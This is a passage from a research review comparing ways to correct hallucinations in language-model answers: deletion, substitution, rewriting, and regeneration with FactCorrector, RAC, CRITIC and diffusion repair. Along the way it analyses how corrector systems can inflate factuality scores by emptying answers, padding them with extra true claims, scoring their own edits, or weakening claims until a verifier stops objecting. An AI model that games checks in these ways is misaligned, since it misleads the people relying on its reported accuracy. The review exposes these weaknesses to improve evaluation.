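| Question answering | 134 | 87.3 | 38.8 | 53.0 | 79.6 |

Rewriting looks most attractive for summaries, where it kept nearly 90% of the text and judged hallucination was only seven points higher than with deletion. In question answering, the difference was 14 points. The verifier's median support score there was 0.562, just above the threshold, compared with 0.971 for summaries, so a slightly different threshold would have sent many more or many fewer question-answering claims to repair. The overall figures mostly reflect data-to-text, which supplied 63% of the answers.

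### Raising a score by deleting more

A corrector can raise its score by dropping text, as EFEC's shortened passages showed. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) describes an extreme case, a system that deletes every claim whose similarity to the retrieved passages falls below a threshold. The system sets the threshold on a sample of checked answers, aiming for a target such as 95% of answers with no unsupported claim left. An empty answer counts as meeting the target.

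They tried this with a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, on 60 questions from Natural Questions. Before filtering, 65.3% of its answers were fully supported. At the 95% target, only 17.2% of the answers kept any claim at all, and 89.1% of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as successes gives the overall score:

(1 − 0.172) + 0.172 × 0.891 = 0.98

The score therefore rises from 65% to 98%, while the share of questions that receive a non-empty, fully supported answer falls from 65% to about 15%. The filter removed less on two other question sets, but it still emptied about half the answers on one and nearly two thirds on the other. Similarity to a passage is a crude test of support. A better test should lose fewer supported answers, but the scoring rule would still count an empty answer as a success.

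*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would detect this. It takes the answers that had enough correct information to answer the question before filtering and counts how many still have enough afterwards. The Leiden experiment has no such measure, so we don't know how many of its shortened answers still answered the question.

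When no source supplies the right detail, a doubtful claim can also be made vaguer instead of deleted. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) have the model write less and less specific versions of a claim, rate its confidence in each, and keep the most specific one that passes a threshold. If its confidence that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897 is too low, for example, it can fall back on the month or the year.

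Across five models and two sets of long answers, this method balanced errors against retained information better than removing claims did, by up to 36% on a summary measure. However, it relies on the model's confidence rather than on evidence. Its last step also rewrites the text from the selected claims, so it protects the original wording and structure less than a minimal edit does.

### Why sound answers changed too

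RAGTruth's annotators had found nothing wrong with 176 of the 916 answers that the detector flagged. The repairs changed 147 of these 176, or 83.5%. The verifier raised more false alarms after the detector's.

Mulakkayala and colleagues tested the verifier by comparing its decisions with the annotators' marks. They could match 6,921 of the claims to exact positions in the answers, with this result:

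| | Annotators marked an error | Annotators marked no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier sent claim to repair | 1,035 | 1,549 | 2,584 |
| Verifier left claim alone | 171 | 4,166 | 4,337 |
| Total | 1,206 | 5,715 | 6,921 |

The verifier sent 1,035 of the 1,206 marked errors to repair, a recall of 0.858. But it also sent 1,549 sound claims, so only 1,035 of the 2,584 repaired claims contained a marked error, a precision of 0.401.

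A verifier can rank claims fairly well and still flag many sound ones, because most claims are sound. This one wrongly flagged 27% of the sound claims, and there were almost five times as many sound claims as faulty ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 would have helped only a little, because it would still have sent 1,098 sound claims to repair and would have missed 254 errors instead of 171.

If the system deletes everything the verifier flags, the share of claims without a marked error rises from 83% to 96%. A score based on that share would show a large improvement without accounting for the loss of 1,549 sound claims, more than a quarter of the total.

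False alarms also add up within an answer. The answers in this experiment contain nearly nine claims on average. If a much better verifier wrongly flagged only one sound claim in ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would still flag something in about 60% of sound answers of that length. Most sound answers would therefore be changed, even if each repair were small and confined to one claim.

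The type of repair affects how much damage a false alarm causes. In the sound answers that each method changed, deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims, substitution 1.75 and rewriting 1.28. Rewriting kept 90.0% of the text of the sound answers, while deletion kept 74.6%. When the verifier is unreliable, a repair that can reword a sound claim has a clear advantage over one that can only remove it, although the reworded claim may not mean quite the same thing.

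The detector also prevented a good deal of damage by leaving alone 1,581 of the 1,757 sound answers in the full test set, so the repairs altered about 8% of all sound answers. But it also kept 203 answers with marked errors from reaching the verifier.

### Whether the sound answers were sound

Some of these false alarms may have been real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-annotated the test set and found unsupported text in 676 answers that previously had no marks. In one case, an illness had affected 100 people according to the source, 95 of them passengers and five crew, but the answer listed "100 passengers and 5 crew". Mistakes like this are easy to overlook, and correctly flagging one would have lowered a verifier's measured precision.

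However, when *LEMON* (2026) used the same Qwen model to mark hallucinations in new answers to RAGTruth's prompts, a check of a sample showed that the model mostly erred by marking too much, especially in question answering and data-to-text. So the true precision may be higher than 0.401, but not all of the false alarms can be blamed on the annotators.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) avoid much of this uncertainty in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* by examining every rejected claim by hand. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions and GPT-4.1-mini check the claims against European guidelines. Of the 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected, 284 were wrong and 235 were rejected by mistake. The rest were rejected because of differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

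Their system rewrote only the rejected claims and reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. However, the corrections introduced 35% of the genuine errors in the final answers.

### How much the judges can establish

The three judges in the Leiden experiment ranked the repairs in the same order but otherwise agreed little. The estimated benefit of deletion was 39.2 points under Qwen and 4.3 under Gemma. Mulakkayala and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of judges and found Cohen's kappa values from 0.07 to 0.48, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

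The judges were especially poor at recognising answers without errors. Before any repair, Qwen passed 25.6% of the answers that the annotators considered clean, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Missing annotations may explain some of this, but Gemma rejected at least 95% of answers in every condition, so its verdicts could hardly reflect any improvement.

Qwen served as both the verifier and the main judge. After deletion, every remaining claim was one that it had accepted as verifier, yet as judge it still flagged unsupported content in 54.4% of the answers. It may have detected problems in the whole answer that were not visible in single claims, or it may have been inconsistent between the two tasks. In either case, the percentage is a poor estimate of how many answers still contained an error.

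Nobody rated the repaired answers for usefulness, completeness or fluency, and all of them came from one collection. Mulakkayala and colleagues therefore decline to name a best repair. They describe the three repairs as operating points on a trade-off between support and preservation, and say that human readers must assess both qualities together to choose between them. Their caution fits the evidence, which supports the claim that deletion leaves less unsupported text and rewriting keeps more of the answer, but doesn't establish how much more error a reader should accept for the extra text.

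### Finding the error before editing

A rewriter also has to work out which part of a rejected claim is wrong. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) tested whether it helps a model to look for the error span first, or to name the type of error, such as a wrong person or information missing from the article. In their system, one prompt scores a news summary against its article and another edits it, for up to five rounds.

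Human judges assessed 292 summaries that GPT-4 had edited in this way. They found 191 consistent with the article when the model had looked for the span, 160 when it had named the type, and 203 when it had done both. Looking for the span also worked better than naming the type in an automated test with another model, Mixtral 8x7B. On a measure based on questions about the summary, looking for the span scored 2.71, naming the type 2.46, and editing with neither step 2.55.

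The advantage of spans over types disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct answers from human annotators, with scores of 2.75 for spans and 2.77 for types. Mixtral's own spans overlapped poorly with the annotators' spans, but its edits were almost as good as when it was given theirs. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning about where the error lies matters more than finding the exact words. Spans are useful to an editor, but part of the benefit seems to come from searching for them.

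On one set of summaries, people who made corrections by hand changed more of the wording than the models did. Their versions had a word-overlap score of 0.76 with the originals, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for the models' versions. Some of these errors evidently needed more than a one-word fix. An older editing system that only deletes wrong names and similar details scored 0.98, mainly because it changed just 6% of the summaries.

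Misidentifying the error at the start can still cause problems when the editing continues for several rounds. One summary said that the lower house of Russia's parliament had approved a bill on new passports for Russian citizens. The annotators had marked "parliament" as the error, but Mixtral picked out the words about the passports. Over three rounds, it changed the sentence to one about a party's proposal to speed up Russian passports for Ukrainians. The score from the automated scoring prompt fell from 3.86 after the first round to 1.53 after the third, which counted as faithful, so the editing stopped.

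## Rewriting a whole answer from a list of its errors

Repairing claims one at a time works badly when little of an answer is worth keeping. In one answer from VELI5, a collection from IBM Research, Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown creator of Bitcoin, stays anonymous by using his real name, appearing at public events and giving interviews. Deleting the false claims would leave almost nothing, and correcting them separately would produce a string of denials. A model can instead write a new answer explaining that Nakamoto used a pseudonym, kept to email and online forums, and gave no interviews.

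That rewrite came from *FactCorrector*, the IBM system that has a model rewrite an answer from a list of its errors. One rewrite can fix all the errors and still read as a single explanation.

### From a graph of evidence to a new answer

FactCorrector finds the errors with an assessor that Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) describe in *FactReasoner*. The assessor splits the answer into atomic claims and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense on its own. It then runs a Google search for each claim and keeps the top three results. A language model compares each claim with every result, including those found for other claims. For each pair, it judges whether the result supports the claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it, and assigns a probability to that judgement.

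These judgements are the links in a graph. Before any evidence, each claim has a probability of 0.5 of being true, and each source has a probability of 0.99. In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one source supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both sources are reliable, the claim's probability of being true is:

P = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.31

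If each source has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim's probability rises to 0.32. The assessor can also link sources to each other. When a third source contradicts the second, it rises to 0.59.

A claim scoring above 0.5 counts as true and one below 0.5 as false. A claim at exactly 0.5, usually because no search result bears on it, counts as unverified. FactCorrector sends the rewriter the false and unverified claims, along with all the evidence linked to the false ones. It doesn't send a list of the true claims, so the rewriter has to infer what to keep.

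The assessor then scores the new answer. If a larger share of its claims has support, the new answer replaces the old one, and the process repeats until that share reaches a chosen threshold. If the share hasn't risen, the system discards the new answer and stops.

### RAC and CRITIC

The method most similar to FactCorrector is RAC (Li and Flanigan, 2024). Both split an answer into claims, but RAC corrects each false claim separately and then revises the answer to match the corrected list. It keeps true claims and claims that the sources don't mention. Li and Flanigan tried removing the unmentioned claims, as FactCorrector does, but got worse results in early tests.

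They also found that correcting every claim, true or false, can make a draft worse. When Llama2-7B-Chat, an older open model, wrote biographies from retrieved documents, about 90.2% of its claims were supported. Support fell to 81.4% when the model corrected every claim, and was 90.7% when it checked the claims first and corrected only the false ones. Without retrieved documents, only 48.7% of the claims in its first drafts were supported, and correcting everything raised this to 79.8%. Checking first raised it to only 50.4%, because the check missed too many errors. How much a system should rewrite therefore depends on how bad the draft is and how accurate the check is.

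CRITIC, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), revises the answer as a whole. A model searches the web, critiques its answer, and writes a new one in response. For factual questions it does this up to three times, stopping early if the answer stays the same.

Gou and colleagues tested this method with the early 2023 ChatGPT on 500 questions from the AmbigNQ dataset. It raised the share of exactly right answers from 51.8% to 62.0%. When they used the answer key to make sure the model rewrote only wrong answers, the share rose to 69.6%. The 7.6-point difference suggests that, without the key, the method spoiled about one in seven of the answers that were right to begin with.

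### Precision, recall and F1@K

The main score for these systems is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. If an answer has n claims and S of them have support, then:

Precision = S / n

Precision alone would reward a system for deleting everything doubtful, so researchers combine it with a form of recall. Ordinary recall would need a list of everything a good answer should contain, which Marinescu and colleagues consider almost impossible to draw up for a long answer. They instead choose a number K, usually the median number of claims per answer in the dataset, and treat an answer with K supported claims as complete:

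Recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2 × Precision × Recall at K / (Precision + Recall at K)

Suppose an answer has ten claims, six of them supported, and K is 10. The table gives its scores before correction and after four different revisions.

| Version | Supported claims | Precision | Recall at 10 | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
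| Delete the four errors | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Correct the four errors | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the errors and add four unrelated true claims | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep the errors and add ten true claims | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Correcting the errors scores higher than deleting them, as it should. But recall at K counts any supported claims, so a system could discard all ten original claims, write ten new true ones and get a perfect score. Leaving every error in place and adding enough true claims also scores higher than deletion. Since this raises precision from 0.60 to 0.80, FactCorrector would accept the padded answer as an improvement.

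The IBM researchers also measure comprehensiveness, the number of relevant facts in an answer divided by that number plus the number missing from it. They take the measure from *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), which tested it on data that had only rough labels for completeness instead of exact scores. The measure compares an answer with background texts, not with an earlier draft, so it too can miss that a correct point was lost if those texts don't contain it.

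### Results on three sets of answers

The IBM team tested the systems on 200 answers from VELI5, 183 biographies written by ChatGPT, and 200 answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave to history questions. The VELI5 questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half the dataset's answers are the forum's most popular replies, and the other half are deliberately false answers that the team had the model Mixtral write.

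The comparison also included two simpler rewriters. One worked from memory, with no evidence and no list of errors. The other had search results for the question but no evidence on individual claims.

The next table gives relative gains, averaged here over the four models that the team tried in each system. A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the average of its old and new values. For example, a rise in precision from 0.70 to 0.93 is a gain of 0.28.

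| Answers | System | Precision | Recall at K | F1@K | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELI5 | FactCorrector | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| | RAC | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| | CRITIC | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| | Search on the question only | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Biographies | FactCorrector | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| | RAC | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| | CRITIC | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
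| | Search on the question only | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| History | FactCorrector | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | RAC | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | CRITIC | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| | Search on the question only | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

FactCorrector has the highest precision gain on VELI5, where it raised precision from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama. However, its lead there over the rewriter that searched only on the question was statistically significant with only one of the four models. On the biographies, it is level with that rewriter and with RAC. Even the rewriter working from memory gained 0.27 on VELI5, though only 0.05 on the biographies. Much of the improvement therefore comes from asking a capable model to answer again with some evidence, and the detailed list of errors adds less than one might expect.

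The history answers had little room for improvement, since most models rated them at 84% to 89% precision before any correction. Rewriting can easily make such answers worse, and CRITIC lowered their average precision with every model.

### True claims that should come back unchanged

The list of errors matters much more when the answer is already right. CONFLICTS is a set of 100 true claims, each paired with one text that supports it and one that contradicts it with misinformation. An ideal system would return every claim unchanged. The IBM team had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether each output still meant the same as the original, and the figures are the percentages that did.

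| System | Mixtral | Llama | Granite | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCorrector | 87 | 60 | 78 | 66 |
| RAC | 87 | 77 | 73 | 89 |
| CRITIC | 41 | 31 | 20 | 9 |
| Search on the question only | 10 | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Memory only | 30 | 17 | 17 | 37 |

The rewriter that matched FactCorrector on the biographies preserved the meaning of at most 19 of these 100 claims. It had no verdicts marking claims to leave alone, and it was prompted to write an answer that reflected all the evidence, including the misinformation. So a major benefit of checking claims first is that it keeps the system from rewriting correct text.

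That protection depends on the verifier. Each item in CONFLICTS is a single claim, so if the assessor accepts it, precision is already 1 and FactCorrector has nothing to rewrite. The assessor had probably rejected by mistake the 40 claims whose meaning changed with Llama. RAC preserved meaning better with Llama and GPT-OSS, and it averaged about 82% over the four models, against 73% for FactCorrector. With Mixtral the two tied on meaning, but RAC reworded the claims far more, with a word-overlap score of 0.54 between its outputs and the originals, compared with 0.89 for FactCorrector.

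### The assessor that scores its own corrections

FactCorrector uses FactReasoner to identify the errors in an answer, to determine whether to accept each rewrite, and to compute the scores in the main results. In each test, the same language model also runs both the correction and the scoring. If FactReasoner wrongly rejects a claim, FactCorrector changes it, and FactReasoner then scores the change as an improvement.

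The acceptance rule further biases the comparison in FactCorrector's favor. FactCorrector discards any rewrite that the assessor scores no higher than the original, so it can hardly score below the original when the same assessor does the final scoring. With this rule, even a mediocre rewriter would show much the same absence of losses on the history answers, which the IBM team presents as a sign of robustness. RAC and CRITIC had no such filter.

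The scores also vary a lot with the model the assessor uses. Before any correction, the history answers scored 89% precision with Llama and 69% with GPT-OSS. That 20-point gap is about as large as FactCorrector's average improvement on VELI5, which is 21 points.

People labelled 62% of the claims in Marinescu and colleagues' set of 157 biographies as supported. The stronger versions of their assessor put the share at 60% to 64% with Wikipedia as the source, and at 77% to 81% with Google results, which FactCorrector uses. Marinescu and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to noisier web pages that seem to support claims when they don't. Some of the extra claims may also be true but missing from Wikipedia.

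Length also inflates precision. On VELI5, Llama's answers grew from an average of 11 claims to 19, while RAC's grew only from 11 to 12. At 78% precision, an 11-claim answer has about 2.4 unsupported claims. If FactCorrector had fixed none of them and added eight supported claims, precision would have risen to 87%, about half the reported improvement. The actual figure of 97% implies that it did remove most of the errors, but the gain in precision overstates how much it corrected.

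A longer answer may also suit its reader less well. One VELI5 question, from a forum for simple explanations, asks what a rainbow would look like if sunlight were polarised. The original answer wrongly claims in about 50 words that no rainbow would form. FactCorrector's version runs to about 185 words and covers sunglasses, internal reflection and the Brewster angle, but it says little more about the question itself than that the rainbow would still form and might look different. Its F1@K is 0.97, compared with 0.32 for the new answer about Nakamoto, which is short and addresses its question directly.

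VELI5 is not an independent test, because FactCorrector wrote its reference corrections. A system that closely matches them has learned to write like FactCorrector, including its tendency to add material. A small model that the IBM team trained on these corrections raised precision by 0.08 to 0.25 on VELI5 but changed it by only −0.04 to 0.05 on the biographies.

A check by human annotators, who judged what had happened to each claim in 30 VELI5 answers, avoids some of these problems. On average, the rewrite corrected 67.4% of an answer's wrong claims and left 26.4% wrong or only partly corrected. It fully preserved 60.9% of the correct claims, partly preserved 9.2% and lost 27.7%. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so a typical rewrite fixed one or two errors and lost about one correct claim.

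Some of the lost claims may not have been needed, since the annotators considered only 72% of the correct claims fully relevant to the question. They also rated the rewritten answers as slightly more relevant overall than the originals. But recall at K rose on VELI5 with every model even as correct claims disappeared, because new supported claims replaced them and the score counted both equally.

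### What happened to rejected claims in cardiology

The cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues tracked individual claims through each rewrite, so it can distinguish the claims that rewriting fixed from those it damaged. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, classified each claim in GPT-5.4's answers as supported, refuted or unverifiable under the European guidelines. If it refuted any, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer using a list of the refuted claims, the reasons, and an instruction to keep everything else. The process stopped when the verifier refuted nothing or after three rewrites.

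The researchers ran this three times with each of four search set-ups, so the 606 rejections cover only 160 distinct claims. The table shows what happened to these claims. "Other" includes claims that did not change, were still refuted at the end, or had different outcomes in different runs.

| Claim the verifier refuted | Ended correct | Weakened | New error introduced | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
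| Contradicted the guideline | 38 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| Agreed with the guideline | 18 | 17 | 15 | 25 | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 3 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Followed a different version of the guideline | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 corrected 38 of the 59 true errors, nearly two thirds, without introducing a new problem. But the verifier also refuted 75 claims that agreed with the guideline, and 15 of these became errors in the rewrite. In these cases GPT-5.4 was following instructions, because its input listed a correct statement as an error and one way to comply was to replace it with a false one.

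A better verifier would have prevented some of this damage. The 15 claims and the four true errors that gained a new mistake account for 44 of the individual rejections. Given the same claims and passages, GPT-5.4 would have accepted the claim in 45.5% of these cases. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may have overlooked some of their mistakes.

The original errors were mostly small. Of the 59, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a shifted threshold or dose, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by presenting a treatment that doctors "should consider" as one that the guideline recommends outright. Only six were invented references to the guideline. A minimal edit is a natural fix for a wrong number, and many of these answers probably didn't need to be rewritten in full.

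### Why vaguer claims survive

The 11 weakened claims in the third row were medically defensible, but the guideline passages didn't support them, so GPT-5.4 weakened them until they passed the verifier. Masimov and colleagues call this safe but acknowledge that it erodes content. The reader learns less from a weakened sentence, but this kind of omission is easy to overlook because the sentence is still there and still true.

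Rewriting weakened 36 of the 160 claims, even though GPT-5.4 was prompted to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge. Of those 36, 28 had not contradicted the guideline.

A corrector that stops when the verifier is satisfied will tend to produce vaguer claims, because vague claims are easier to defend. If a specific claim A implies a weaker claim B, then B is true whenever A is true, and it may be true even when A is false. So:

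P(B) ≥ P(A)

If claim B is a vaguer version of claim A, any source that contradicts B also contradicts A, but many sources contradict only A. Making a claim vaguer can therefore remove an objection but cannot logically create a new one.

The cardiology guidelines set the threshold for one kind of abnormal heart rhythm at 170 beats per minute. Two answers gave 175, and the verifier missed the mistake. If the verifier had refuted the claim, changing 175 to 170 would have stopped the loop. Changing "at least 175 beats per minute" to "a high atrial rate" would also have stopped it, because no passage contradicts that phrase, but a doctor would have no number to use.

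The system rewrote an answer again only if a claim was refuted, so a claim could also pass by becoming impossible to check. Depending on the search set-up, 85% to 95% of runs ended with no refuted claims. This figure includes real corrections, weakened claims, and errors that the verifier no longer detected.

FactCorrector is stricter, since it tells the rewriter to remove unverified claims, but it may still favor weaker claims because a source is more likely to support them. One example in its prompt also shows the rewriter how to hedge. The source in that example states that George has three siblings but names four, and the sample answer is "Either George has three siblings, or George has four siblings." That answer is fair when the source contradicts itself, but if the rewriter copies this pattern whenever the assessor finds a stray contradiction, it will make firm and correct statements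 uncertain.

Precision and F1@K don't measure the loss of specificity, because "the bridge opened in 1934" and "the bridge opened in the 1930s" each count as one supported claim. Goren and colleagues' method keeps the most specific version that passes, whereas a loop that stops at the first acceptable version can miss a more specific one that would also have passed.

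## When one wrong fact affects the rest of the passage

One of the reasoning questions in RARR's tests is whether the cartoon character Homer Simpson needs the fingers of both hands to count to five. PaLM answered that Homer has five fingers and two hands, so one hand is enough. RARR found an article that mentions his four fingers and changed the 5 to a 4. It left the rest of the answer alone, including the conclusion that one hand is enough, which no longer follows.

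This edit scores very well on RARR's own measures. It changed one character out of 147, for a Pres_Lev of 0.99, and the article supports the new number. But the answer to the question is as wrong as before, and the edit has made the passage contradict itself.

The sentences about counting are dependent claims, which hold only if an earlier statement in the passage holds. RARR checks the passage against web pages but never compares the sentences with each other. A search is also unlikely to find a page on whether Homer can count to five on one hand. Gao and colleagues suggest that further editing for logical coherence could help.

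Later statements can also depend on a fact more loosely. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) gives the example of a research paper whose dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80. The research paper also calls the dataset "medium-scale" and "neither tiny nor sprawling". Both descriptions are now wrong, although neither contains the number that changed.

Other statements elaborate on the wrong person or thing. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, who developed Japan's first arc lamp. The model named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and the city where a demonstration took place. If a corrector changes only the name, those details become claims about the right engineer, Ichisuke Fujioka, and any that were true of the other man may now be false.

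These passages can be corrected without regeneration. The Homer passage needs only a few more words changed, and changing them all would still be a minimal edit. The difficulty is finding every sentence that has to change. Regeneration seems to avoid that search, because the model writes each sentence with the corrected fact in its context.

### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues measured how much of an answer changes when its first error changes. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B the same 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, mostly on obscure topics. In 128 of the 600 answers, the model stated a wrong fact and then made at least one claim that built on it. They excluded 17 of these because the model had hedged or refused, which left 111 answers, 72 of them from ALLaM-2-7B, the smallest model.

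They compared four conditions:

| Condition | Text before the error | The wrong fact | Text after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| B | Kept | Replaced with the correct fact | Generated again |
| C | None: the model answers the question afresh in one sentence | – | – |
| D | Kept | Replaced with a different wrong fact | Generated again |

In conditions B and D, the model received its own answer up to the error, followed by the new fact, and continued writing from there. Annotators then counted the later claims that a reference contradicted or didn't support.

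In condition A, 92.5% of the answers had at least one failing claim. After the correct fact was inserted and the rest regenerated, 48.1% did. The average number of failing claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so the drop wasn't caused by the models writing less.

A different wrong fact worked about as well as the correct one, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that the first error causes the later ones. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both conditions, 54.6% had no later error after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the wrong one, a difference well within chance. The models also rarely had the right information, answering only 2 of the 111 questions correctly in condition C.

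Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. Any replacement may interrupt the elaboration that the original fact started. Alternatively, some of the later errors may have been separate inventions that a new continuation happened not to repeat. The second explanation is quite plausible because every answer was selected for having a claim built on an error, so a new continuation would probably look better whatever came before it.

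An in-place edit corrects the fact and keeps the old continuation, but no condition tested this. Condition A gives the nearest estimate, since an in-place edit would leave the same later sentences. A few of those sentences might become true once the name is corrected, but most answers would presumably still contain an error.

Nearly half of the regenerated continuations also contained errors, though. The models had little stored knowledge of their subjects and were given no evidence beyond the one inserted fact. A corrector that regenerates the rest of a passage therefore needs sources for that text as well as for the corrected fact.

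### Summaries that go out of date

A summary can be accurate when written and wrong a day later. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) compares local repair with full regeneration for such summaries.

Their repairs use a masked diffusion model. Most language models write from left to right, but this type starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. The repair has three steps:

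1. A detector reads the updated source and the old summary, and scores each token by how likely it is to need changing.
2. The system blanks out the tokens with the highest scores.
3. The diffusion model, LLaDA, fills the blanks using the updated source and the surviving words, which it can't alter.

In the main version, LLaDA works on four candidate texts at once. The system periodically compares them with the source and continues from the better matches.

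To train the detector, the researchers blanked out parts of accurate summaries and of their sources, then had LLaDA fill the gaps in the summaries. They labelled every word that differed from the original as an error. This method takes little effort, but it trains the detector to flag harmless paraphrases as errors.

The main test set, StreamSum, contains news stories that Claude Opus 4.6 invented based on real articles. Each story has four or five updates, with later ones overturning something in earlier ones. In one story, two missing backpackers are feared caught in floodwater, then turn up alive on higher ground. The researchers kept stories whose final summary had weak support in the early updates but strong support in the full set of updates. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, wrote a draft from the first half of each of the 500 test stories. The same model did the full regeneration,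 using the whole story.

The second set, DialogSum, consists of everyday conversations, which the researchers also cut in half. Later turns in a conversation contradict the earlier ones less often, so the system repaired only the quarter of the summaries that the detector scored as most in need of it.

AlignScore in the next table is an automatic estimate of how well the full source supports a summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The edit distance counts tokens and runs from 0 for an unchanged draft to 1 for a complete change. DCR is an older method in which a left-to-right model finds errors, writes a critique and revises the summary.

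| Method | DialogSum: AlignScore | Edit distance | StreamSum: AlignScore | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old draft | 0.851 | 0 | 0.543 | 0 |
| Local diffusion repair | 0.879 | 0.09 | 0.690 | 0.31 |
| DCR | 0.865 | 0.13 | 0.717 | 0.27 |
| Full regeneration | 0.826 | 0.77 | 0.860 | 0.87 |

On StreamSum, regeneration was clearly the most faithful and replaced nearly all of the text. Local repair improved faithfulness by a little under half as much. DCR did slightly better than diffusion and had a smaller edit distance, so the diffusion model isn't the reason to prefer local repair here.

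One of the researchers also checked summaries of ten StreamSum stories by hand, without knowing which system had written which summary. All ten regenerated summaries were fully supported, compared with three of the local repairs and none of the drafts. The drafts averaged 3.7 outdated claims, and the local repairs averaged 1.7.

Zou and colleagues broke down the results by what the later news had changed. The fifth column of the next table, calculated from their scores, gives local repair's improvement over the draft as a share of regeneration's improvement.

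| What changed | Summaries | AlignScore: draft → local repair | Regeneration | Share of regeneration's gain | Edit distance: local repair | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 206 | 0.531 → 0.691 | 0.853 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Outcome | 235 | 0.556 → 0.691 | 0.863 | 44% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Who was responsible | 19 | 0.518 → 0.647 | 0.878 | 36% | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| Market or financial result | 16 | 0.509 → 0.696 | 0.845 | 56% | 0.43 | 0.89 |
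| Status | 10 | 0.533 → 0.688 | 0.938 | 38% | 0.40 | 0.88 |

These edit distances are somewhat higher than the overall averages, presumably because of a difference in how the researchers calculated them.

Local repair gained most on financial results, numbers and changes of status, which are all concrete substitutions. Zou and colleagues explain that a changed outcome or a new culprit often requires coordinated changes to several claims. The pattern fits the idea that some claims depend on others, but the evidence for it is weak. Only the first two groups are large, and local repair's gains in them differ by less than 0.03. Local repair gained a good deal on status changes, but regeneration gained far more. Regeneration also did better than local repair in every other group, including numbers, where a small edit should be enough.

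The repaired texts show one reason for this. In the draft of a story about a gambling industry award, RoyalSpin Casino was leading the early count, "but organizers caution that the race is still wide open". LLaDA replaced the outdated ending and kept the conjunction, so in the repaired summary RoyalSpin was leading, "but organizers relocated the ceremony to Amsterdam". Both halves are true, but the conjunction no longer makes sense.

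Another draft described a rise in Japanese shares, with the Nikkei index reaching a high "above 42,800 points". The shares later fell. In the repaired version they reverse their gains, but the sentence still ends with the index "briefly reaching a new all-time intraday high", now of 42,800 points. The old clause fits awkwardly with the new one, and changing "above" to "of" made a correct figure slightly wrong.

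### Where local repair scored higher

On DialogSum, the conversation supported the regenerated summaries less well than the drafts, even though LLaMA had read all of it before writing them. Local repair scored highest, but its AlignScore fell from 0.879 to 0.858 when it repaired every summary instead of a quarter of them, so more editing can harm drafts that are mostly sound.

But a summary can leave out the second half of a conversation without lowering its AlignScore. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Terra grade the DialogSum outputs. It rated 64% of the local repairs as fully supported, compared with 54% of the regenerated summaries, and found fewer new errors in the repairs. However, on a scale from 0 to 2 for including the later information, local repair scored 0.54 and regeneration 1.96, so local repair did better on factual accuracy partly because it left information out.

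In a further test, the system blanked out random words in the same DialogSum summaries, and AlignScore still rose from 0.851 to 0.873, about four fifths of the gain when the detector chose the words. Much of the improvement evidently came from letting LLaDA refill parts of the summary with access to the source, so it is doubtful that the repairs succeeded by finding the errors.

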